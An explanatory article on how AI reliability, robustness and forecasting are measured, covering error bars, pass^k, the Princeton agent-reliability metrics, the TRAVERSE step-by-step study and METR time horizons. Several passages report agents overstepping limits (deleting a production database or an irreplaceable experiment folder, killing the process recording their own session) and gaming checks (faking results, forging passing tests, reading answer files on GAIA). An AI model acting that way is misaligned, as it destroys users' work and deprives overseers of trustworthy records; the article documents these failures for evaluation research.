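# How the reliability, robustness and interpretability of advanced AI systems are measured and forecast

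## What does it mean to measure a safety property?

Measuring a safety property of an AI system means putting a number on a feature, other than capability, that affects how much harm the system may do. Reliability, robustness and interpretability are three such properties. Most current work concerns large language models, which learn from very large bodies of text to produce text of their own, and agents, which are language models that use tools such as a web browser or a code editor to carry out tasks over many steps. According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), every major AI laboratory now publishes safety evaluations before it releases a model, and regulators have begun to treat these evaluations as the main evidence for oversight decisions.

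### Capability and the three properties

A system's capability is which tasks it can perform, and how well, under given conditions. Evaluators call what it tends to do its propensity. A model may be able to write a convincing fraudulent email and still refuse nearly every time someone asks. More of a capability never hurts a system's chances of success, but *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) points out that too little or too much of a tendency can. For example, an assistant deletes files without asking if it has too little caution and asks permission before every step if it has too much. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) therefore uses test tasks that each have a lower and an upper limit for the tendency being measured.

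Reliability is how consistently and predictably a system does its task when nobody is attacking it. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) gives the example of an agent that gets through a maze on one attempt and fails in the same maze on the next. An average score can hide this inconsistency. An agent that always solves the same half of its tasks and an agent that solves every task half the time both score 50%, but a user can learn which tasks the first agent will fail and plan accordingly.

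Robustness is how well performance or good behaviour holds when inputs or conditions change, whether by accident or through an attack. An assistant that can answer "What's on my calendar tomorrow?" should give the same answer when the user types the question in lower-case shorthand. It should also ignore an instruction planted by an attacker to move $5,000 out of the user's bank account.

Interpretability is how far people can correctly explain or predict a model's behaviour from its internals, meaning the numbers it computes between input and output. Suppose a bank's model turns down a loan application. An analyst who inspects the internals might conclude that the applicant's postcode caused the refusal, and predict that a different postcode would reverse it. If the model still turns down the application with a different postcode, the explanation was plausible but wrong.

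Authors divide these properties differently. NIST, the US standards agency, follows an engineering standard in defining reliability as performing as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, treat robustness as part of reliability, along with consistency, predictability and safety, and exclude deliberate attacks. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, distinguish robustness, which means staying reliable under non-ideal conditions, from safety, which means not causing harm. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, instead define a robust system as one that behaves safely in a wide range of circumstances. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, count even a correct answer as a failure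 if it rests on invalid reasoning.

None of these choices is wrong, but "reliability scores" from different papers may measure quite different things. Pan and colleagues say that a reliability claim needs a definition of failure, a statement of the operating conditions, and evidence gathered under those conditions, and that it lapses when the conditions materially change.

Rabanser and colleagues also hold that their four dimensions are independent of capability, so a modest system can be highly reliable within its limits while a very capable one is unreliable. This independence is a matter of definition, and researchers still have to measure whether the four dimensions improve with capability in practice.

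### From a phenomenon to a number

In a 2021 request for research proposals, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt defined a measurement as any reproducible quantity, or set of quantities, tied to a phenomenon of interest. This includes accuracy on a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule), a curve showing how accuracy changes with a network's width, and the accuracy with which a simple classifier can extract a fact from a model's internals. It also includes how often a model repeats any of a few hundred common misconceptions. Human raters can also turn many subjective judgements into measurements.

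Steinhardt's list of non-examples includes a single anecdote, a thought experiment, a theorem, and a method for improving performance. Each can be valuable. An anecdote about a chatbot threatening a user shows that the behaviour can occur, but it gives no rate to compare with next year's model. A theorem's conclusion applies to a real network only if the network satisfies the theorem's assumptions, which somebody still has to check. Steinhardt emphasised measurement because he thought many of the most important risks had not yet been operationalised, that is, turned into something researchers could count.

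An evaluation is the whole procedure that produces a result, from tasks and conditions to scoring and analysis. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) sets out the steps. It comes from NAAIMES, a network of government evaluators whose ten members include the United States, the European Union and Japan. Evaluators first decide why they are testing and what they want to measure. They then choose test items (individual questions or problems), fix the wording of the prompts and the number of trials (attempts) per item, and decide how to score the output. The grader is often another language model that applies a written rubric, and NAAIMES advises checking a sample of its scores against human judgement. Evaluators do a small run before the full one to catch bugs. Even careful scoring does not establish that the test measures the property it is named after, which psychologists call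 construct validity.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, works through the last stage with an invented model. The model answers the 5,000 questions of MATH, a mathematics benchmark, and each answer scores 1 or 0. It gets 65.5% right. The questions are a sample of all those that someone might have written, so the score carries sampling error. For right-or-wrong scores, with p the share correct and n the number of questions, the standard error is

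√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.655 × 0.345/5,000) ≈ 0.0067,

or about 0.7 percentage points. Going 1.96 standard errors either side gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 64.2% to 66.8%. Miller's second invented model scores 63.0% on the same questions. Because both models faced the same items, he subtracts their scores question by question, which removes much of the noise, and finds a gap of 2.5 points with an interval from 1.2 to 3.8. The first model really is better at this kind of question.

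The formula assumes that the questions are independent, but often they are not. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage tends to miss several of the questions about it. Using results from Anthropic's models, Miller found that the correct standard error for DROP was three times the one the formula gives.

The error bar also depends on what the score is meant to measure. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published in February 2026, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider universe of similar questions. Accuracy on the wider universe needs a wider interval because the choice of questions adds uncertainty. Two models can therefore differ clearly on a benchmark without firm evidence that they differ in the skill it is meant to test.

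A different problem is that the usual error bars are unreliable on small benchmarks. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of evaluations with known true scores. With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. When a model passes every question, p(1 − p) is zero, so the error bar has zero width, even if there were only 20 questions. They recommend Bayesian or Wilson intervals instead. For 20 passes out of 20, the Wilson interval runs from about 84% to 100%.

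### When nothing goes wrong

Safety tests often end with no failures. The usual error bar is useless in that case, but the trials still give an upper limit on the failure rate. If the true failure rate is p, then n independent trials all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that probability is 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for small p gives p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

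A run of 520 prompts without a failure, the size of the AdvBench set of harmful requests, therefore rules out failure rates above about 0.57%. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and showing that it is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000. Even at a rate of 1 in 100,000, a service that handles ten million requests a day would fail a hundred times a day. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) traces such bounds back to 1934 and cites work from 1993 on the very large number of trials needed to establish very small failure probabilities.

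Clean results are still evidence, but their strength depends on the failure rates being compared. Kaur, who works at a security firm's research lab, asks how much a clean run should shift belief between two possible failure rates, one half the other. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, 520 clean prompts cut the odds on the higher rate by a factor of nearly 14, which is strong evidence. If they are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result cuts the odds by a factor of only 1.3.

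Better probing can provide more evidence than extra prompts. Kaur considers an attack campaign that would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If it fails, that is as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts in the 0.1% case. The success rates are illustrative, and evaluators rarely know them for a real campaign. An attack that works equally well on safe and unsafe models provides no evidence of whether a model is safe, however high its success rate.

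This arithmetic is valid only if the trials are independent and resemble real use. Three hundred rewordings of each of 1,000 prompts make 300,000 trials, but if rewordings of the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together, the effective number may be much closer to 1,000. Developers' published counts are hard to use for a related reason. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compares one selected result from each of several developers. OpenAI's came from repeated attempts at a single task, Anthropic's counted challenges with 30 attempts at each, and Google's allowed between 5 and 30 attempts depending on difficulty. A "0%" reported without a denominator and a rounding rule is even less useful, because it doesn't establish that there were no failures; four failures in 1,000 also round to 0%.

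### Scoring confidence

A system that sometimes fails is less of a problem if it signals when it might fail. Many models can output a confidence level with an answer, as forecasters do with predictions about events, so the same scores can be used to evaluate both.

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches how often answers are right, so 80% of answers given at 80% confidence should be correct. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. Here, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a score ranks a random right answer above a random wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

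Take three invented models that each answer ten questions and get six right.

| Model | Stated confidence | Average calibration gap | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% on five questions (four right), 40% on the other five (two right) | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| B | 60% on all ten | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| C | 99% on the six right answers, 90% on the four wrong ones | 0.37 | 0.32 | 1.00 |

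For model A, the four right answers at 80% contribute 0.2² = 0.04 each, and the wrong one contributes 0.8² = 0.64. The two right answers at 40% contribute 0.36 each, and the three wrong ones contribute 0.16 each. The total is 2.0, and dividing by ten gives 0.20.

Model B is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't help a user decide which answers to check. Model C is badly overconfident, yet a user who distrusted any answer with confidence below 95% would catch every error. The Brier score penalizes both faults, which is why Rabanser and colleagues use it as their summary of predictability. They report it as one minus the usual value, so higher is better.

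AUROC ignores how common the positive cases are, so it can mislead when misbehaviour is rare. A monitor that catches 90% of bad actions and wrongly flags 1% of good ones would have a respectable AUROC. But if one action in 10,000 is bad, the monitor raises about 110 false alarms for every bad action it catches.

### Scaling laws and forecasts

Bengio and colleagues use "scaling laws" to mean systematic relationships between the ingredients of AI development, such as model size, data and computing power, and the resulting performance. The fitted formula is usually a power law, y = a·xᵇ, where x is the ingredient, y the quantity of interest and b the exponent. Taking logarithms of both sides gives log y = log a + b·log x, so a plot with logarithmic scales on both axes shows a straight line with slope b.

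Suppose a family of models fails on 8% of tasks at some level of training compute, on 4% at ten times that level, and on 2% at a hundred times. On base-10 logarithmic scales, each tenfold increase in compute is one unit and each halving of the failure rate is a drop of 0.30 units, so the exponent is about −0.30. Even at this steady rate, going from 8% to 1 in 100,000 would take about thirteen tenfold increases in compute. Small errors in the exponent also lead to larger forecast errors at greater distances. If the true exponent were −0.25, the failure rate after six tenfold increases would be twice the forecast. A percentage that rises with scale, such as the share of attacks that succeed, cannot follow a power law indefinitely because it must flatten out before it reaches 100%.

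One way to forecast a safety property is to fit a trend to its measured values across model sizes or release dates and extend it to a model that does not exist yet. The forecast depends on the trend continuing even as developers change how they build and train their systems.

A developer can also use earlier evidence to predict how one particular model will behave. For instance, they can test a finished but unreleased model on a sample of past conversations and estimate how often it will misbehave in the next million. This evidence is much closer to what is being predicted. The main danger is that the sample differs from what users go on to do, or is too small to contain the rare failures that matter most.

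Human judgement is used when there is no suitable trend or test. Experts or practised forecasters state a probability or a range, using whatever information they think relevant, and are later judged against the outcome. For yes-or-no questions, a natural baseline is the Brier score of exactly 0.25 that a forecaster gets by answering 50% every time.

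## How is the reliability of an AI agent measured?

Most agent benchmarks report mean accuracy, the share of tasks that the agent completes. To measure reliability, evaluators also have to repeat the tasks, vary the conditions, ask the agent how sure it is, and examine the steps it took.

### Repeating the same task

The simplest measure is pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds on the same task in all of k separate runs. If the agent succeeds on task t with probability p_t, and the runs are independent, its score over T tasks is

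pass^k = (p₁ᵏ + p₂ᵏ + … + p_Tᵏ)/T.

Two agents with the same mean accuracy can differ widely in pass^8, the chance that all eight attempts at a task succeed. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on every task has a pass^8 of 0.9⁸, or about 43%, while an agent that always succeeds on 90% of tasks and never on the rest has a pass^8 of 90%. The older measure pass@k, which counts a task as solved if at least one of k attempts works, reverses their order, giving the first agent nearly 100% and the second 90% when k is eight. Pass@k suits a programmer who can test eight attempts and keep the one that works, but pass^k is more relevant to a refund desk, where each customer gets one answer.

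Evaluators need at least k runs of each task to estimate pass^k directly. For each task, the standard estimate is the fraction of all possible groups of k runs in which every run succeeded. If an agent succeeds in four of five runs, six of the ten possible pairs contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 60%. Estimating pass^8 from the same five runs would require an assumption about how the agent would perform in further runs.

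A low pass^k can mean that an agent is inconsistent or that it can't do many of the tasks. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University developed a framework partly to distinguish between these two causes. They released it as a preprint in February 2026 and published the final version later that year at ICML, a machine-learning conference.

### Twelve metrics in four dimensions

The Princeton team drew on fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers assess how often a component fails separately from how bad the failure is. The team also considered recent AI failures. In 2024 a New York City chatbot for businesses gave ten journalists different wrong answers to the same question, and in 2025 a coding assistant from the company Replit deleted a production database despite explicit instructions not to make such changes. The team chose twelve metrics, of which four measure consistency,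 three robustness, three predictability and two safety. Each is scored from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

Outcome consistency is the metric closest to pass^k. The team runs each task K times, records the observed success rate p̂, and gives the task a score of

(2p̂ − 1)² = 1 − 4p̂(1 − p̂).

Here p̂(1 − p̂) is the variance of the pass-or-fail results, and multiplying by 4 scales it so that an even split scores zero. With five runs, a task scores 1 if all five succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if the split is four to one, and 0.04 if it is three to two.

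The preprint had a faulty version of this formula, which four readers independently spotted. According to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's website of current scores, the formula gave every task with mixed results a score below zero, which the calculation then raised to exactly zero. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan report in *New Paper* that the preprint's outcome consistency scores ranged from 30% to 75%. Because of the error, these scores are in effect the share of tasks on which all runs agreed. Princeton University's *Methodology*, a companion page, still gives the faulty formula.

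Two further consistency metrics compare the actions in different successful runs of a task. One compares how often each type of action occurs, and the other compares the order. An agent that sometimes charges a customer's card before checking the stock, and sometimes checks first, scores perfectly on frequency but low on order. The fourth metric covers resources such as cost and time. It is exp(−CV), where CV is the standard deviation divided by the mean, averaged over the resources. An agent whose costs typically vary by half their mean scores about 0.61.

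All three robustness metrics have the same form:

R = min(accuracy under changed conditions/baseline accuracy, 1).

The changed conditions are tool failures, altered data formats, and rephrased instructions. An agent whose accuracy falls from 80% to 68% when users rephrase their requests scores 0.85 (68/80).

After each task, the agent rates its confidence, and its predictability score is one minus the Brier score of those ratings. The team reports calibration and AUROC separately.

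The safety metrics depend on a list of rules, for example that the agent must not expose personal data or carry out destructive operations. A language model reads the record of each run and marks any violation as low, medium or high severity, with weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. The safety score is

1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity of those violations),

where a task with several violations counts at its worst one.

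Overall reliability is the plain average of consistency, predictability and robustness. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because an average could hide rare disasters. An agent that commits one high-severity violation, such as wiping a database, in every 100 tasks gets a safety score of 0.99. Including that score would raise the overall average of almost any agent. An agent that commits a trivial violation in four of every 100 tasks also gets 0.99, so readers need the counts of severe violations even when safety is scored separately.

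### The experiment and its results

The preprint tested 14 models released over 18 months. The final paper tested 15, released from early 2024 to mid-2026, although the abstract by Rabanser and colleagues on the conference website still lists 14. Six of the 15 come from OpenAI, five from Anthropic and four from Google. In late November 2026 the tracker also covered 15 agents, and its newest models were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. The results don't cover the models the leading companies released that autumn.

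Each model worked as an agent on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 general-assistant tasks that require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, where the agent talks to a customer and changes bookings or issues refunds in a database. The team used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. Including the faulty tasks made agents look more overconfident than they were, because the answer key marked some of their correct work as wrong.

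Every agent attempted each task five times. Where a model allowed it, the team set to zero the temperature, which controls the randomness in choosing each word. The remaining variation came from sources such as rounding in the computer's arithmetic and changes in server load. Rabanser and colleagues warn that zero temperature may make agents look more consistent than they would be at the settings that maximise accuracy. Other tests used five paraphrases of each task, tool failures injected with a probability of 20%, and changes to names and formats.

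They found that accuracy rose steeply over the 24 months, while reliability rose only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

| Agent | Accuracy | Consistency | Predictability | Robustness | Overall reliability | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least accurate | 16.7% | 0.72 | 0.43 | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
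| Most accurate | 80.0% | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Highest overall reliability | 74.6% | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.99 |

About four-fifths of the gap in overall reliability between the least and most accurate agents comes from predictability. The least accurate agent was badly overconfident. The most accurate one was much better calibrated, but its AUROC was only 0.54, so its confidence barely distinguished the tasks it had failed from those it had completed. Across models, calibration has improved noticeably, while how well confidence separates successes from failures has improved on τ-bench and stagnated or worsened on GAIA.

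Agents were more consistent in which actions they took than in the order they took them. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest this is because larger models have more ways to solve a task. Most agents coped well with tool failures and altered formats, but some lost a good deal of accuracy when the instructions were reworded. On τ-bench, the newest models broke far fewer rules than older ones, and the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

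The team also had to fix its test because agents working on GAIA tasks could open a folder containing the answer to each task, could see the benchmark's name in file paths, and in many cases went straight to websites that host the answers. The final results come from a version that prevents all three.

### Does reliability need its own score?

Rabanser and colleagues argue that two agents with equal accuracy can fail in very different ways. They accept that a sufficiently capable agent would be reliable at the limit, since an agent with 100% accuracy is perfectly consistent, but they say current agents are far from it. In their post on the preprint, they say that unpredictability stops mattering for high-stakes autonomous work at 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy. They doubt that agents based on language models are on track to get there.

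They also concede that reliability, though improving more slowly than accuracy, may not be improving slowly in absolute terms. A linear extrapolation of their preprint data has agents reaching 100% reliability in about three years. They reject this extrapolation because they expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. Two years of data from two benchmarks are too little to confirm or rule out that expectation.

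A review on PREreview, a site for open reviews of preprints, recommended accepting the paper but questioned several of its choices. According to the review, equal weights make little sense across different uses, because a bank, for example, should worry more about violations than about variable running costs. Both benchmarks are general-purpose and leave out fields such as medicine and law. Self-reported confidence can change with the wording of the question, and the language model that judges severity may be unreliable. In the final version, Rabanser and colleagues describe the metrics and their aggregation as subjective design choices, and say users may reweight or drop dimensions, since a brainstorming tool, for example, should not produce the same ideas every time.

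The reviewer also asked whether the metrics are correlated. The tracker's scores suggest that at least overall reliability is strongly correlated with accuracy, with a coefficient of about 0.92 across the 15 agents. Part of this correlation comes from the formulas. An agent that claims 100% confidence in every answer gets calibration and predictability scores equal to its accuracy, so it can raise both just by solving more tasks. The most accurate agent, at 80.0%, scored 0.80 for calibration and 0.81 for predictability, almost exactly what it would have scored by claiming 100% confidence every time.

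Other parts of the scale narrow the differences between agents. Robustness is measured relative to an agent's own baseline, so the least accurate agent scored 0.92 and had little room to improve. It also scored 0.80 on outcome consistency, largely because an agent that solves few tasks fails most of them every time. The finding that reliability "lags" accuracy therefore depends partly on the design of the overall score. Individual metrics are better evidence, particularly the poor AUROC on GAIA and the sensitivity to rewording, because neither follows automatically from high accuracy.

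### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

The Princeton tasks are hard enough that inconsistency and inability are difficult to separate. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Google researchers Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) instead tested 18 models on a benchmark of questions that most people find easy. It has 544 prompts, some with images. One prompt asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The prompts come in 136 families of four closely related versions, and a model passes a family only if it answers all four versions correctly across repeated attempts. The researchers call this measure family pass^4.

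The five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try. On the stricter family pass^4, they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. The top scorer was OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Faisal (2026) in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. Some drop is inevitable when more answers have to be right, because four independent answers that are each 97% likely to be correct will all be correct only about 89% of the time. But the top five scored 100% on the more lenient family pass@4, which counts a model's best attempts, so they evidently had the ability and didn't apply it every time. The gap between the two measures was far larger for weaker models, reaching 80 percentage points for one that passed only 18.6% of families under the strict rule.

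*Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers on the exam. The most common faults were misjudging a position, direction or path in an image and miscounting objects. Giving models more time to reason helped much less with images than with text.

The benchmark is good at exposing inconsistency but unsuitable for estimating how often a typical user will encounter it, because Kelly and colleagues selected questions that models had failed. They kept a seed question only if at least one of five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, got it wrong at least once in four attempts, and they required that a failure look absurd to a person. Every task is also a single question and answer without tools, so the results describe the models inside agents and don't cover what can go wrong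 over many steps.

### Harm on the way to a correct result

Repeated runs still reveal little if the evaluator looks only at the final answer. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,518 agent runs step by step and released many of them as a benchmark called TRAVERSE. Of these runs, 1,851 were tasks in a computer terminal, 565 involved fixing real software problems, and 102 were analyses of biological data. Human annotators marked the first mistake in each run, meaning the first step that was wrong on the evidence the agent had at the time and led away from a solution. Two annotators worked independently and agreed well on which step it was, with a kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.73.

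In the software and terminal runs, the researchers classified 6,967 mistakes into 78 types. Faulty actions, such as invalid commands, were the most common kind, but most of them followed from earlier errors. The first mistake was more often in reasoning or planning.

After a first mistake, agents solved the task in only 30.5% of runs. In 38.5% of these runs, they never acknowledged the error in their later reasoning, and they spotted it without an error message or other visible sign in only about one run in seven. Mistakes also came in clusters. In the software runs, the chance of a wrong step was 3.0% after a correct step and 40.4% after a wrong one. A forecast that treats steps as independent would therefore be wrong about how failures accumulate.

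Feedback seems to matter more than whether an agent notices its own mistakes. Software agents missed the mistake while reasoning in 76% of cases, yet they solved 72% of their tasks because failing tests exposed errors they had overlooked. Terminal agents usually noticed their mistakes but solved only 19% of their tasks. Rahman and colleagues treat these comparisons as provisional because the samples are smaller.

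The researchers also checked every run for unsafe actions, including runs that the benchmarks had scored as solved, and found 65 such actions. None was necessary for the task, 75% were irreversible, and in 97% the agent acknowledged no risk. One agent ran out of disk space while building a project and deleted the largest folder it could find. The folder held the only copy of a long-running experiment, so weeks of computation were lost, but the run was still scored as a success. Another agent killed the process that was recording its own session, and its task was also scored as solved. Some agents faked results or forged a passing check, mostly on open-ended scientific tasks that had no automatic test to detect this.

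Even if each of the 65 unsafe actions came from a different run, they would account for under 3% of all runs. The true rate is uncertain because language models made the final decision about which actions were unsafe, and the two used disagreed more on this than on anything else. The examples still show that passing a benchmark doesn't rule out serious damage. In the Princeton framework, such actions would lower an agent's safety score but not its accuracy.

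Both projects rely on language models to read long records, and TRAVERSE tests how well such models do this. Six leading models tried to find the first mistake in failed runs, and the best picked the right step in 26.8% of software runs and 32.3% of terminal runs. Judging whether a software run contained any mistake was easier, but the models erred in different directions. GPT-5.5 caught 82.0% of the faulty runs, but about two in five of the runs it flagged were sound. Claude Opus 4.6 caught only 31.7% of the faulty runs. Judging rule violations is a different task, but these results support the reviewer's worry that the choice of judge could change an automated safety score considerably.

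A judge trained to find mistakes may do better. Rahman and colleagues trained a small model, Scout, on their step-by-step labels, and it located an agent's first mistake more accurately than the much larger models did. When Scout chose the best of several attempts at each task in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks done in a computer terminal, the success rate rose from 81.8% for a single attempt to 90.2%, with no change to the agent.

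## Can reliability on long tasks be predicted?

An agent's success rate on tasks of one length doesn't show how it will do on longer ones. The best-known attempt to relate success rate to task length is the time horizon, which METR, a California nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced in March 2025. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the task length at which an agent is expected to succeed with a stated probability, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long a human expert needs, not how long the agent takes.

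### How METR estimates a time horizon

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes the procedure for the 228 software tasks that METR used until November 2026. Software engineers made timed attempts at each task, typically about four, and METR took the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable timings, often because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate instead. Each AI model then made about eight attempts at each task, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, and a program marked the results.

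METR next fits a logistic curve to each model's results. If p is the chance of success on a task of length t, the curve is

log(p/(1 − p)) = β·log(h/t), or equivalently p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β).

Fitting the curve to the data gives h and β. When t equals h, the logarithm on the right is zero and p is 50%, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope β determines how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. With β = 1 and a horizon of four hours, an agent succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. Statisticians call this curve log-logistic.

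*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, METR, November 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. In March 2025 the longest was about an hour, and the doubling time was about seven months.

The update also included work that is hard to score, where models are improving but remain weaker. METR staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

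### How far to trust the number

METR (2026) cautioned in January that its error bars had historically been about a factor of two in each direction, and were widening as it ran out of tasks hard enough to test the best models. On METR's older tasks, for example, Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

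Horizons also depend on the kind of work. METR found similar horizons for mathematics and software, but 40 to 100 times shorter ones for using a computer by sight. METR also warns that a horizon is not the time an agent can work unsupervised. Salman, Halgamuge and Susnjak (2026) note in *Resource Constraints and Performance in Agentic AI Systems* that a horizon does not show that an organisation can delegate every shorter task.

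METR's estimate of the growth rate is more certain than its estimates of the time horizons. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated both in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time could also change if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, a bias that remains untested.

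Doubling the time a task takes people may not always make it harder for AI models by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks taking people two minutes and tasks taking them 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI models. Extending a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

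### A constant chance of failure

A 50% success rate is too low for most unsupervised work, so users need to know how much shorter a task must be before the agent is dependable. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple answer. Suppose that an agent has the same small chance of failing, λ, in each minute of a task, measured in human time, and that one failure ruins the task. Its chance of getting through t minutes is (1 − λ)ᵗ, which for small λ is close to e^(−λt). The 50% horizon h is the length at which this equals one half, so λ = (ln 2)/h and

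chance of success = 2^(−t/h).

The horizon then works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

Solving for t gives the longest task that an agent can do with success rate p:

t = h × log₂(1/p).

If the 50% horizon is 27 hours, the 80% horizon is 27 × 0.322, or about 8.7 hours, and the 99% horizon is 27 × 0.0145, or about 23 minutes. Each further "nine" of reliability divides the horizon by about ten, so the 99.9% horizon is a little over two minutes.

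Ord found that this curve fitted METR's original data about as well as the logistic one, although it has one adjustable number instead of two. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose 50% horizon was 59 minutes, the curve predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. METR estimated 15 minutes, and the difference is within the margin of error.

People's success rates fell more slowly with task length than a constant hazard rate would predict. They succeeded on about half of 1.5-hour tasks and more than 20% of 12-hour ones. Ord's essay gives 6.25% as the constant-hazard prediction for 12 hours, but the formula gives 2⁻⁸, or about 0.4%, so the gap is larger than he suggested.

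### Evidence that the hazard falls

The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next moment of a task, given no failure so far. Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which lets this rate change as the task goes on:

chance of success = 2^(−(t/h)^k).

If k = 1, this is Ord's model. If k is below 1, the hazard falls with time, and if k is above 1, it rises. With k = 0.6, for example, the hazard drops by about a quarter whenever the elapsed time doubles.

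Hamilton found k below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for people. More capable models had lower hazards overall, but k was not clearly related to model size. Because of Hamilton's findings, Ord concluded in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) that his earlier hypothesis was probably wrong. A falling hazard means an agent does better than he had predicted on tasks longer than its 50% horizon, and worse on shorter ones.

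The table compares the curves for an agent whose 50% horizon is 27 hours. With a log-logistic slope of 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, the ratio METR measured for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Most newer models have had somewhat lower slopes.

| Failure model | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on a 54-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 8.7 hours | 23 minutes | 25% |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 4.1 hours | 1.4 minutes | 35% |
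| Log-logistic, β = 1 | 6.8 hours | 16 minutes | 33% |
| Log-logistic, β = 0.8 | 4.8 hours | 5.2 minutes | 36% |

The Weibull curve and the shallower log-logistic curve give nearly the same 80% horizon and nearly the same success rate on 54-hour tasks, where there is data to test them. Their 99% horizons differ by a factor of almost four. The gap can be much larger in fits to real results. In one example from Ord, the Weibull 99% horizon is a twentieth of the log-logistic one.

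METR's data aren't enough to tell which curve is right. Hamilton found that the Weibull curve fit better for seven models and the log-logistic for seven, with the log-logistic fitting slightly better overall. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before looking at the data. Hamilton estimates that telling the two apart with very easy tasks would require more than 10,000 to 20,000 of them, and failures on easy tasks might not resemble failures on long ones.

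### Why a falling curve may not mean a falling hazard

METR uses different tasks at different lengths, and some are harder per minute than others. If an agent had a half-life of one hour on half of the tasks and 100 hours on the rest, its overall success rate would fall from 100% to 75% over the first hour of task length, but only from 47.5% to 44.8% between eight and sixteen hours. The hazard would be constant within every task, but it would seem to fall steeply across the whole set because almost all the long tasks the agent completed would be the easier kind.

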